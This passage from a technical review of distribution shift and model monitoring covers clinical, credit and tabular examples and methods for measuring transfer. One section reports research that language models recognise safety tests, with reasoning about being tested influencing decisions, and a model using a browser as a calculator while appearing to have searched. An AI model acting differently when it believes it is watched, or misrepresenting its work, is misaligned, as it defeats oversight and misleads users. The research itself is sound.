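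A p-value depends on the number of images as well as on the size of the shift. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the proportion of men, samples of 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1. Samples of 4,000 images gave one below 0.05, but only once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 images. Testing repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing changes and an operator runs an independent test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%.

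Operators monitor inputs despite these defects because inputs are available immediately and labels often are not. A patient's outcome may take months to emerge, and paying radiologists to label images is expensive. Kore and colleagues add that labels can mislead when the population changes. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women because 90% of its patients used to be men. The check shows an error rate of 9.2%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the check still shows 9.2% until someone notices that the inputs have changed. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify a method.

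### Hospitals during the pandemic

Kore and colleagues applied their monitor to 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The monitor that combined features and outputs raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and again some time after the first wave ended. AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly level throughout.

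Judged by AUROC, the alarms were false. But none of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so a stable AUROC doesn't show that the classifier remained as useful to doctors. A program also generated the labels from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have changed its accuracy. Averaging across findings hides changes too. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single findings moved more.

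*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports alarms that coincided with real declines in performance. The study used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor computed MMD on the model's outputs and raised an alarm when one hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests it ran (blood tests used for heart failure and clots). Both changes lowered performance for several groups of patients. AUROC fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease, and the BNP change lowered it by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. These declines were among the largest of many subgroups, so the typical effect was smaller.

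The monitor raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. Comparing the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window detected one in April 2020. The performance declines the study describes followed shifts the monitor had detected, so they don't show how often performance fell without an alarm.

### A risk score for five million veterans

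The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that estimates each patient's risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year, keeping the coefficients at their 2016 values. In the table, patients count as flagged if their scores are in the top tenth. The last three rows are calculated from the study's counts.

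| Scores from December of | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans who died or entered hospital | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Flagged veterans who did so | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Share of all such veterans who were flagged | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

Between 2016 and 2020, 19 of the model's inputs shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory results. AUROC and accuracy remained stable, but the proportion of flagged veterans who later died or entered hospital fell by four percentage points, a decline that tracking only AUROC and accuracy would have missed. Kolla and colleagues estimate that it amounts to 18,288 more false positives.

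The input drift probably did not cause most of that fall. The model always flags a tenth of veterans, and it caught about the same share of deaths and admissions every year. If it had caught exactly the 2016 share in 2020, the drop in deaths and admissions alone would have reduced the proportion to 14.4%, almost the observed value. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model on 2016 data without the inputs they suspected, and performance declined just as much.

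The timing supports the same conclusion. About two thirds of the fall had already occurred by the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes came in early 2020. Most of the input shifts appeared only between 2019 and 2020. A monitor of those inputs would have missed most of the decline and later raised an alarm about a different change.

Here, too, the performance drop is a poor measure of the transfer gap. A model trained on new data would have had to catch 62% of outcomes instead of 48% to get back to 18.3%.

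### Credit

Lenders commonly monitor each input with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the input's range into bins, record the share of applicants in each bin at training time (pᵢ) and now (qᵢ), and compute

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.25 as a serious shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) argues for a statistical test instead of a fixed threshold. One reason to prefer a test is that the PSI expected by chance depends on sample size. With B bins and samples of n and m applicants from the same distribution, it averages about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins, that is 0.09 with 200 applicants in each sample and 0.0002 with 100,000. The index can also jump when a very small bin grows, because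 the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old shares is then large.

*CredWise* (2026) compares loans from 2007 to 2016 with later ones. The PSI for the share of a borrower's credit limit already in use rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. For interest rates, it rose from 0.07 to 0.15 over the same period, and for annual income it was only 0.01 in 2018. The 0.33 would trigger an alarm under the usual rule, but *CredWise* rightly says that such a shift does not show that the model has got worse.

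In another credit study, whether the models still performed well depended on the measure used. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three models on loans from a later period. Their AUROC was slightly higher than on loans from the original period, but their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise), got worse by 0.047 to 0.049. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same even if every predicted risk is half of what it should be. A lender who only ranks applicants would therefore see no decline, while one who sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities could lose money.

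Part of the change in the Brier score may be unavoidable. If every borrower's predicted risk is the average default rate p, the score is p(1 − p). A rise in defaults from 15% to 22% would then increase the score from 0.128 to 0.172, even if the predictions matched the new rate. The models ranked borrowers only a little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.66, so their situation is close to this simple case. The study does not treat the worse Brier score as evidence of concept shift.

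### Hidden variables in tables

In tables of personal and financial records, concept shift, a change in P(y | x), seems to be the usual reason for large drops in accuracy. The main evidence comes from *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, first published as *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, in which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts between places and periods in public tabular datasets. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 source–target pairs, and they attributed most of the fall to concept shift in about 80% of these. Concept shift is again the most prevalent type in the current version, which covers eight datasets, although research has concentrated on covariate shift.

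Missing variables are a plausible reason why a model's performance can change when its inputs do not. Suppose a hospital records age and blood pressure but not whether patients live alone. Among patients with the same recorded values, those who live alone have a 30% risk of readmission and the others 10%. If half live alone, the overall risk is 20%. If the share rises to 80%, the risk becomes 26%, although the recorded inputs may have the same distribution as before. If so, the model's outputs also have the same distribution, and monitoring inputs or outputs will not reveal the change. A measure such as the CJSD can detect it, but it needs labels.

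Later work supports this explanation. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, report that hidden variables of this kind are common in standard tabular benchmarks. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with an input in every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls, because the hidden variable differs between environments. Adding inputs that carry information about the hidden variable improves transfer, even if those inputs do not cause the outcome. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studies 7,650 shifts between places in three datasets, contrasts tables with photographs, where the person labelling can see nearly everything that determines the label, so labelling rules stay fairly constant and shifts are usually in the inputs.

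Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on every distribution within a chosen radius of the training data. These methods did no better than ordinary training. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the radius or the way distance was measured.

### Why the cause stays uncertain

If inputs and performance change in the same months, that does not show that one change caused the other, because real-world events usually change several things at once. The pandemic, for example, changed who came to hospital, which tests doctors ordered and how often patients were admitted. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, therefore sorts changes into temporal, population and workflow drift but does not treat the three as separate causes.

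A system in use can also change the labels it is judged against. If flagged veterans receive extra care and so stay out of hospital, they count as false positives, and the score appears less accurate the more hospital stays it helps prevent. Lenders have a related problem because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The next section describes how to split a performance drop into a part due to inputs and a part due to labels, but even this split does not show what changed the inputs or the labels.

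### Alarms that respond to the loss

A monitor can also raise a false alarm by responding to feature changes that don't affect the model's outputs. The X-ray classifiers tested by Badea and colleagues turn each image into 1,024 features h and compute five outputs as Wh + b, so the features can change in 1,019 independent directions without affecting any output. In six trials that shifted the features in such directions, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on a summary of the features raised an alarm every time, while MMD on the outputs never did.

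They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of how much the Brier score would worsen. Neither feature-based signal predicted this more accurately than the average rise seen in other cases. However, MMD on the features ranked best for predicting declines in AUROC, so no signal was best for both measures. Both classifiers scored below the researchers' minimum AUROC, so the study tested the monitors on models that were not good enough for medical use.

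Tests for harmful shift track the loss instead. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains the version by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which needs a stream of labelled cases. The test computes a lower bound on the running risk, which is the model's average risk over all time steps since deployment. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the source risk. A shift that lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged should therefore not trigger an alarm.

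The bound has to remain valid however often the operator checks it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) achieves this with imaginary bets. If the highest acceptable error rate is 10%, for example, the bettor can start with a capital of 1, which is multiplied by 0.9 after each correct prediction and by 1.9 after each error. The expected capital stays at 1 if the error rate is exactly 10% and shrinks if the rate is lower. In either case, an alarm set to go off when the capital reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so over the whole life of the system. If the error rate rises to 20%, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 70 labelled cases. A rise to 11% would take far longer to detect and would require smaller bets.

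A shortage of labels still limits monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on an estimator that supplements a few labels with a second model's predictions. Suppose the second model predicts that the deployed model has an error rate of 12% over 10,000 unlabelled patients. For 200 patients with labels, the true rate is 15% but the second model predicted 11%. Adding the 4-point difference to 12% gives an estimate of 16%. The small sample affects only the correction, so the estimate is precise if the second model is accurate.

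### Tests and real traffic for language models

Before release, developers test a language model on prompts they have written or selected. Here the tests are the source distribution and real conversations are the target. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the two at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of the real ones. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a typical test name.

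By the earlier formula, that is an H-divergence of about 1.9 out of a maximum of 2. The model being tested can itself tell the two apart, so its behaviour may well depend on the difference. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests for deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A monitor also judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

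Telling a model that it is in real use does not remove the difference between test and deployment prompts. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were in a test, apparently because of the prompts' wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. A model's silence about testing is therefore weak evidence that it does not distinguish the two. More realistic tests may narrow the difference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in deployment prompts.

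Williams and colleagues tried to remove the difference by taking real conversations with an older model, deleting its last reply and having the new model write one. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecasts and later rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for test prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

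The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The largest errors remained even with closely matched conversations, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

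Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. The rate of the typical misbehaviour also varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. However, OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so the traffic records alone do not show how much of this variation came from new conversations and how much from new instructions.

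## What an evaluation of transfer should measure

Anyone who can obtain labels for the target data should measure the model's loss on it before measuring the distance between the two distributions. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because it doesn't show how well a model trained on the target data would have done, how much of the result is due to chance, or why performance changed.

### The transfer matrix

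To build a transfer matrix, researchers use the same learner to train a model on each distribution, then test every model on fresh examples from every distribution. The accuracies below are invented examples for two hospitals, A and B.

| Model trained at | Tested at A | Tested at B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 78% |
| B | 85% | 90% |

The rows give the performance drop. A's model scores 92 − 78 = 14 points lower at B than at A, and B's model scores 90 − 85 = 5 points lower at A than at B. The columns give the transfer gap. At B, A's model scores 90 − 78 = 12 points lower than B's model, and at A, B's model scores 92 − 85 = 7 points lower than A's model.

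A symmetric distance has only one value for this pair of hospitals, so it can't show that B would lose more than A by importing a model. An average over both directions can't distinguish the drop from the gap. The two drops average 9.5 points and so do the two gaps, because both averages subtract the same imported accuracies from the same home accuracies. The overall averages match in the same way for a matrix of any size.

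In real transfer matrices, the effect of training on A and testing on B often differs from the effect of the reverse. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, generated eight types of training question from one collection of neuroscience papers. They fine-tuned language models on mixtures of these types, always leaving out the type they tested, and measured each type's effect relative to an average source. On Qwen3-32B, training on definitions raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 points, while training on those questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The two directions differed measurably in 14 of 28 pairs on this model and in 13 on a model from another family. Chance would produce only one or two. *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in detecting Parkinson's disease from brain recordings.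 Models trained on other groups of patients did well on one group, but models trained on that group did less well on the others.

A transfer matrix should also label clearly which dataset was used for training and which for testing. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained an object detector with the same recipe on each of four image datasets. Transfer between two of them, COCO and Objects365, scored 0.286 in one direction and 0.046 in the other, but the table's headings and the text disagree about which is which. The transfer gaps are 0.09 and 0.15 if the headings are right, but −0.09 and 0.33 if the text is right.

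Even a correct matrix can be used to rank models in different ways. Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, tested six models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs, using five datasets and ten random splits of each. The table shows R² (1 means perfect predictions) for two of the models and one transfer, from the CTRPv2 dataset to CCLE. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

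| | UNO | GraphDRP |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on CTRPv2 | 0.841 | 0.855 |
| Trained on CTRPv2, tested on CCLE | 0.631 | 0.598 |
| Trained and tested on CCLE | 0.796 | 0.746 |
| Performance drop | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Transfer gap | 0.165 | 0.148 |

UNO has the smaller drop, but GraphDRP has the smaller gap because its home-trained model is weaker. The difference between their gaps is no larger than the usual variation between splits. UNO is the better choice for predictions on CCLE because it is more accurate there.

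Partin and colleagues also divide each model's score on a new dataset by its score on its own training dataset. They warn that a model called tCNNS looks transferable on this ratio mainly because it does badly on its own training dataset. Dividing instead by the score or loss of a model trained on the new dataset gives the transfer gap as a ratio. *Orderbook Feature Learning and Asymmetric Generalization in Intraday Electricity Markets* (2025) does this for the German and Austrian markets, and also trains on both markets together. Any matrix should include joint training if the user could choose it.

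The home scores have to come from examples that are new to the model. Partin and colleagues caution that their random splits can put the same drug or cell line in both the training and test data, which inflates accuracy. If this raises the home scores more than the other scores, both the drop and the gap look too large. Hospitals can reduce the problem by keeping all of a patient's scans in either the training data or the test data.

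### What to vary and what to report

Models that fit the source equally well can perform differently on the target, so each cell of the matrix needs more than one training run. *A Language-Guided Multimodal Foundation Model for Zero-Shot and Multi-Task Brain Signal Analysis* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds for transfers to datasets with a standard test set. A hospital that will install only one model needs to know the spread, because an average of 78% could come from four runs at 82.5% and one at 60%. If the user has not yet chosen an architecture, the evaluation should also test several, since a gap measured for one network may not hold for another.

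The effect of training set size can easily be mistaken for an effect of the distribution. In the drug study, CTRPv2 was the best source and has 58 times as many examples as gCSI, one of the two worst. Partin and colleagues attribute CTRPv2's success to its size and the variety of its drugs and cells. Training on equally large samples from each source would separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between the sources.

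Comparing models trained on equal amounts of data is useful scientifically, but the user may need to know which model to use now. Suppose a model trained at hospital B needs 20,000 labelled scans to reach 90%, but B has only 400, which are enough for 75%. Hospital A's model scores 78% on B's scans. The transfer gap is then 12 points at the full size and −3 points with B's current 400 scans. B should use A's model for now, but could gain 12 points over it by collecting the full 20,000 labelled scans and training its own.

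Chance affects the accuracy measured within each group. If a model's true accuracy is 78% in each of 20 groups, and the test includes 50 patients from each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 67%. A fresh sample from that group would show whether the problem is real. Chance can also make a model look too good in a small group. A model that makes no errors on 30 patients could still have an error rate of nearly 10%.

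Predicted probabilities can be inaccurate even where the model's accuracy is acceptable. If A's model has an average confidence of 92% at both hospitals, its confidence matches its accuracy at A but is 14 points higher than its accuracy at B. A doctor who orders a further test only when the model is unsure would order too few tests at B.

The evaluation should also use the loss that matters in practice, because equally accurate models can do different amounts of harm. At 78% accuracy, a model makes 88 errors on 400 patients. Suppose a missed case of pneumonia does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1, a model with 60 missed cases and 28 false alarms has a total loss of 628, while one with 20 missed cases and 68 false alarms has a total loss of 268.

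### How many target labels are enough

If a model is right for 78% of 400 randomly chosen target patients, the standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 400) = 0.021

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, or ±4 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 74% and 82%. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients, and a margin of ±1 point takes about 6,600. Repeated scans of the same patients add less information than scans of new patients. If the 400 scans were four from each of 100 patients, and the model got each patient's scans either all right or all wrong, the margin would be ±8 points.

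The transfer gap compares two models, and testing both on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. Some patients are hard for any model, and in a paired comparison they cancel out. Let b be the share of patients for whom only the home-trained model is right, and c the share for whom only the imported model is right. The gap is b − c, and its standard error with n patients is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

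In the invented matrix, the gap at B is 12 points. If b is 15% and c is 3%, testing both models on the same 400 patients gives a margin of ±4 points. Testing each model on its own sample of 400 would give ±5 points, and the paired test needs only about 250 patients, instead of 800, to reach ±5.

Testing both models on the same patients reduces the required sample size more when the models usually agree. Suppose their accuracies are 80% and 78%, with only the first model correct for 4% of patients and only the second correct for 2%. Estimating the difference in accuracy to within ±2 points then takes about 570 patients with a paired test, but about 3,200 per model with separate samples. Pairing can't reduce the sample needed to measure the performance drop, because its two accuracies come from different populations.

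These margins account only for which patients happened to be in the test set, not for variation between training runs or the chance that next year's patients will differ from this year's.

### Splitting a drop into inputs and labels

Once a drop is established, its cause affects the remedy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide it into parts due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. Let r_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x with the source's labels, and r_Q(x) the same with the target's labels. The two can be compared only at inputs that occur in both distributions, so the method uses a shared input distribution S with density

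s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the source and target input densities. The drop is then the sum of three differences:

R_Q(h) − R_P(h) = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

An invented example with three age groups shows what each difference measures.

| Age | Share of source | Share of target | Error at source | Error at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
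| Under 40 | 60% | 0% | 5% | – |
| 40 to 70 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Over 70 | 0% | 60% | – | 30% |

The overall error rises from 7% to 26%. Only the middle group occurs at both hospitals, so it makes up the whole shared distribution. Moving from all source patients to this group raises the error from 7% to 10%, because the group is harder than the source average. Replacing the source's labels with the target's raises it to 20%, and moving to all target patients raises it to 26%. The 19-point increase therefore splits into 3 points for inputs, 10 for labels and 6 more for inputs. The last 6 count as input shift even though nobody can tell whether the labelling rule for patients over 70 differs between the hospitals.

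Real inputs rarely fall into neat groups, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. When the two samples are the same size, they weight each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. The weighted average loss on the source examples estimates E_S[r_P], and the weighted average loss on the target examples estimates E_S[r_Q].

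One test of the method used a model that predicts employment from census records. The model was trained on data from West Virginia without information on education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in how labels relate to inputs, with a standard error of about one point, and 2.1 points to a change in the inputs themselves. This was correct because people in Maryland tend to have more education, which the model couldn't take into account. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education reached 70% in Maryland. In another test, the training data covered only people aged 25 or under, and the method correctly attributed nearly all of the drop to inputs that were rare or absent in training.

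The split also helps explain why aligning features can fail. On satellite images from later years, DANN, the adversarial alignment method, did no better than ordinary training. Cai and colleagues applied the split to each network's own features and got the following results, in percentage points.

| Part of the drop | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Features, source to shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
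| Labels given the features | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Features, shared to target | 4.62 | 1.49 |

Alignment removed most of the loss due to changed features, but a new loss of about the same size appeared in the relation between features and labels. The theory of the joint error λ allows for this outcome.

The method needs labelled target examples and enough overlap between the source and target inputs, and it works only for average losses. It also explains the drop in performance from source to target, which may differ from the gap between the transferred model and one trained on the target. If the target hospital's diagnoses contain more random mistakes, the method attributes the extra error to the labels, but those mistakes would also raise the error of a model trained there. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the split to subgroups. Before the search, an expert has to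 set the smallest subgroup size and the smallest decline of interest, which helps to avoid flagging trivial differences.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

When target labels are missing, a model's confidence scores can be used to estimate its accuracy. Averaging the scores on the target would give an estimate of 92% in the invented example, where the true accuracy is 78%. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs labels only from the source. A's model is right for 92% of fresh patients at A, so ATC uses the threshold that 92% of those patients' confidence scores exceed. Suppose it is 0.7. If 80% of B's patients have scores above 0.7, the estimated accuracy at B is 80%.

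The table gives the average error of such estimates in percentage points, after rescaling each network's confidence to match its accuracy on source data. ATC here uses a score based on the probabilities of all classes. The "disagreement" method trains two copies of the model and estimates the error rate as the share of target cases on which they differ. LIVING-17 groups ImageNet categories into broader classes, so researchers can test a network on subtypes that its training data lacked. The last column roughly estimates how many labelled target examples would match ATC's average error if the true accuracy were 78%.

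| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC | Labelled examples equivalent to ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 1,700 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 430 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 70 |
| LIVING-17, known subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 60 |
| LIVING-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 | 8 |

ATC was the best of these methods on every shift in the table. It was as informative as well over a thousand labelled images on the natural ImageNet shifts, but only about eight on new subtypes. Someone without target labels may not know which of these situations applies.

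No refinement can remove this uncertainty entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the model, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine target accuracy only if further assumptions fix how target labels depend on inputs. In the earlier example, 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a shadow on their scans. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia whenever a scan has the shadow. At the source, where 10% of patients are ill, it is wrong for 11% of patients. The shadow appears on 17% of scans at the source and 31% at the target.

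The classifier's target error is 13% if this is label shift, with pneumonia now more common, and 18% if it is covariate shift. The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases. If the relation between shadows and pneumonia can change in any way, the error could be anything from 0 to 100%.

According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence tends to overstate accuracy after a shift, and ATC can remain badly biased when the relation between scores and errors changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the labelling rule stays the same. It studies the harder case in which the population changes and the data develop faults at the same time.

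Other recent work tries to improve the estimates. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares ATC and related methods with versions that treat each class separately. The per-class versions could help if a model is overconfident mainly about one diagnosis. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that evidence from the tested model alone becomes less reliable as the model's predictions become biased, so it adds evidence from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. This can catch errors that the tested model makes with high confidence, but a foundation model is unlikely to detect that one hospital has changed its definition of pneumonia.

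These estimates are still useful for deciding how to spend a labelling budget. If ATC predicts 91% accuracy at one hospital and 70% at another, it is sensible to start labelling at the second, although a few dozen labels from the first would help detect a change that the model's confidence doesn't reflect.

### Testing a distance as a stand-in

A distance between distributions may still be useful when measuring the loss each time is impractical. Whether it works depends on the decision it will inform, so that decision should be fixed before the test. A hospital choosing among five imported models needs the distance to rank sources for one target, so the test should measure how many points of accuracy the hospital loses by taking the closest source instead of the best one. A regulator deciding whether a model may be used without local testing needs a cut-off, so the test should measure how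 often a transfer below the cut-off has an unacceptable performance gap.

Evaluators also have to fix the features, the bandwidth and any cut-off before the final test. In the driving simulations described earlier, changing the size of the autoencoder alone turned a nearly perfect choice into a bad one. The final test should then use shifts that played no part in choosing these settings. For shifts between hospitals, this means holding out whole hospitals, both as sources and as targets.

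Siboni and Rostami provide a good model for this step, although they predict transfer from earlier training runs rather than from a distance. They recorded their predictions for new mixtures before training on them, and in two tests the predictions had less than half the error of a baseline that assumes the mixture makes no difference. They also used their predictions to choose question types for training, and compared this with choosing the types whose text was most similar to the target's. Models trained on their choices scored 3 to 16 points higher on two of the harder neuroscience tasks, though each comparison used a single training run. The pattern of helpful and harmful sources was similar across model sizes but agreed much less well with results on a second collection of texts, so a stand-in validated on one kind of data needs a new test on another.

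Evaluations need simple baselines because many things predict accuracy. Source accuracy, the size of the source dataset, the general difficulty of the target and a label-free estimate such as ATC all take very little effort to check. If labelling data from 50 target patients and testing every candidate model on them leads to better model choices than the distance does, the distance adds little.

In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) show both how to run such a test and how easily its result can mislead. They used DANN to transfer pneumonia detectors in both directions between each pair of five chest X-ray datasets. For each dataset, they measured how well a fixed network's features separated healthy from ill patients. They compared this measure with published ones and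 assessed significance by shuffling its values among the datasets. Transfer towards the dataset with better-separated classes gave a higher AUROC than transfer in the opposite direction in all ten pairs with DANN, and in eight without it.

The study gives a p-value of 0.001 for the ten correct predictions, which treats the pairs as independent. But the pairs come from only five datasets, and one of the 120 possible orders of those datasets gets all ten right, so 0.008 is a fairer figure. The rule may also mostly identify the easier target, because the two directions use different test patients. That would not help a hospital looking for a source, which has only one target. Subtracting the AUROC of a model trained on the target's own data would have removed much of the difference in difficulty.

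The measure also requires diagnoses from both datasets, which limits its use for predicting whether a method meant for unlabeled targets will succeed. Hossain and colleagues also used target labels to pick the best point in each training run, and they acknowledge that a user without labels would not get the same scores. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

The number of independent shifts limits what any such test can establish. Four datasets can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the smallest p-value from shuffling them is about 0.04. Approving transfers below a cut-off requires far more evidence. If ten independent shifts fall below the cut-off and all ten transfer well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5% requires 59 successes in a row, and the result applies only to future shifts of the same kind.

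### When a distance between distributions is enough

Some decisions don't depend on a model's loss. A team with 50 unlabelled image collections and money to label five can use distances between the collections to discard near-duplicates or to find collections unlike anything it already has. A mistake at this stage wastes some labelling effort but doesn't put an untested model into use. Someone who has divided a dataset at random can also compare the parts to check that the division was random.

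Distances are also useful for finding faults in a data pipeline. If a laboratory starts reporting blood glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, the recorded values become 18 times smaller. Comparing the old and new values in that column reveals the change immediately, without any diagnoses, and the operator should correct it even if the model remains accurate. The same is true of images with black and white reversed, or a column that is suddenly empty.

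Simple distances computed separately for each input are best for finding faults in the data, because they show which column changed. A distance computed in the features of a trained network may miss a fault if the network learned to ignore that kind of change. Neither type of distance will find a fault in the labels, such as an export that swaps the columns for two diagnoses.
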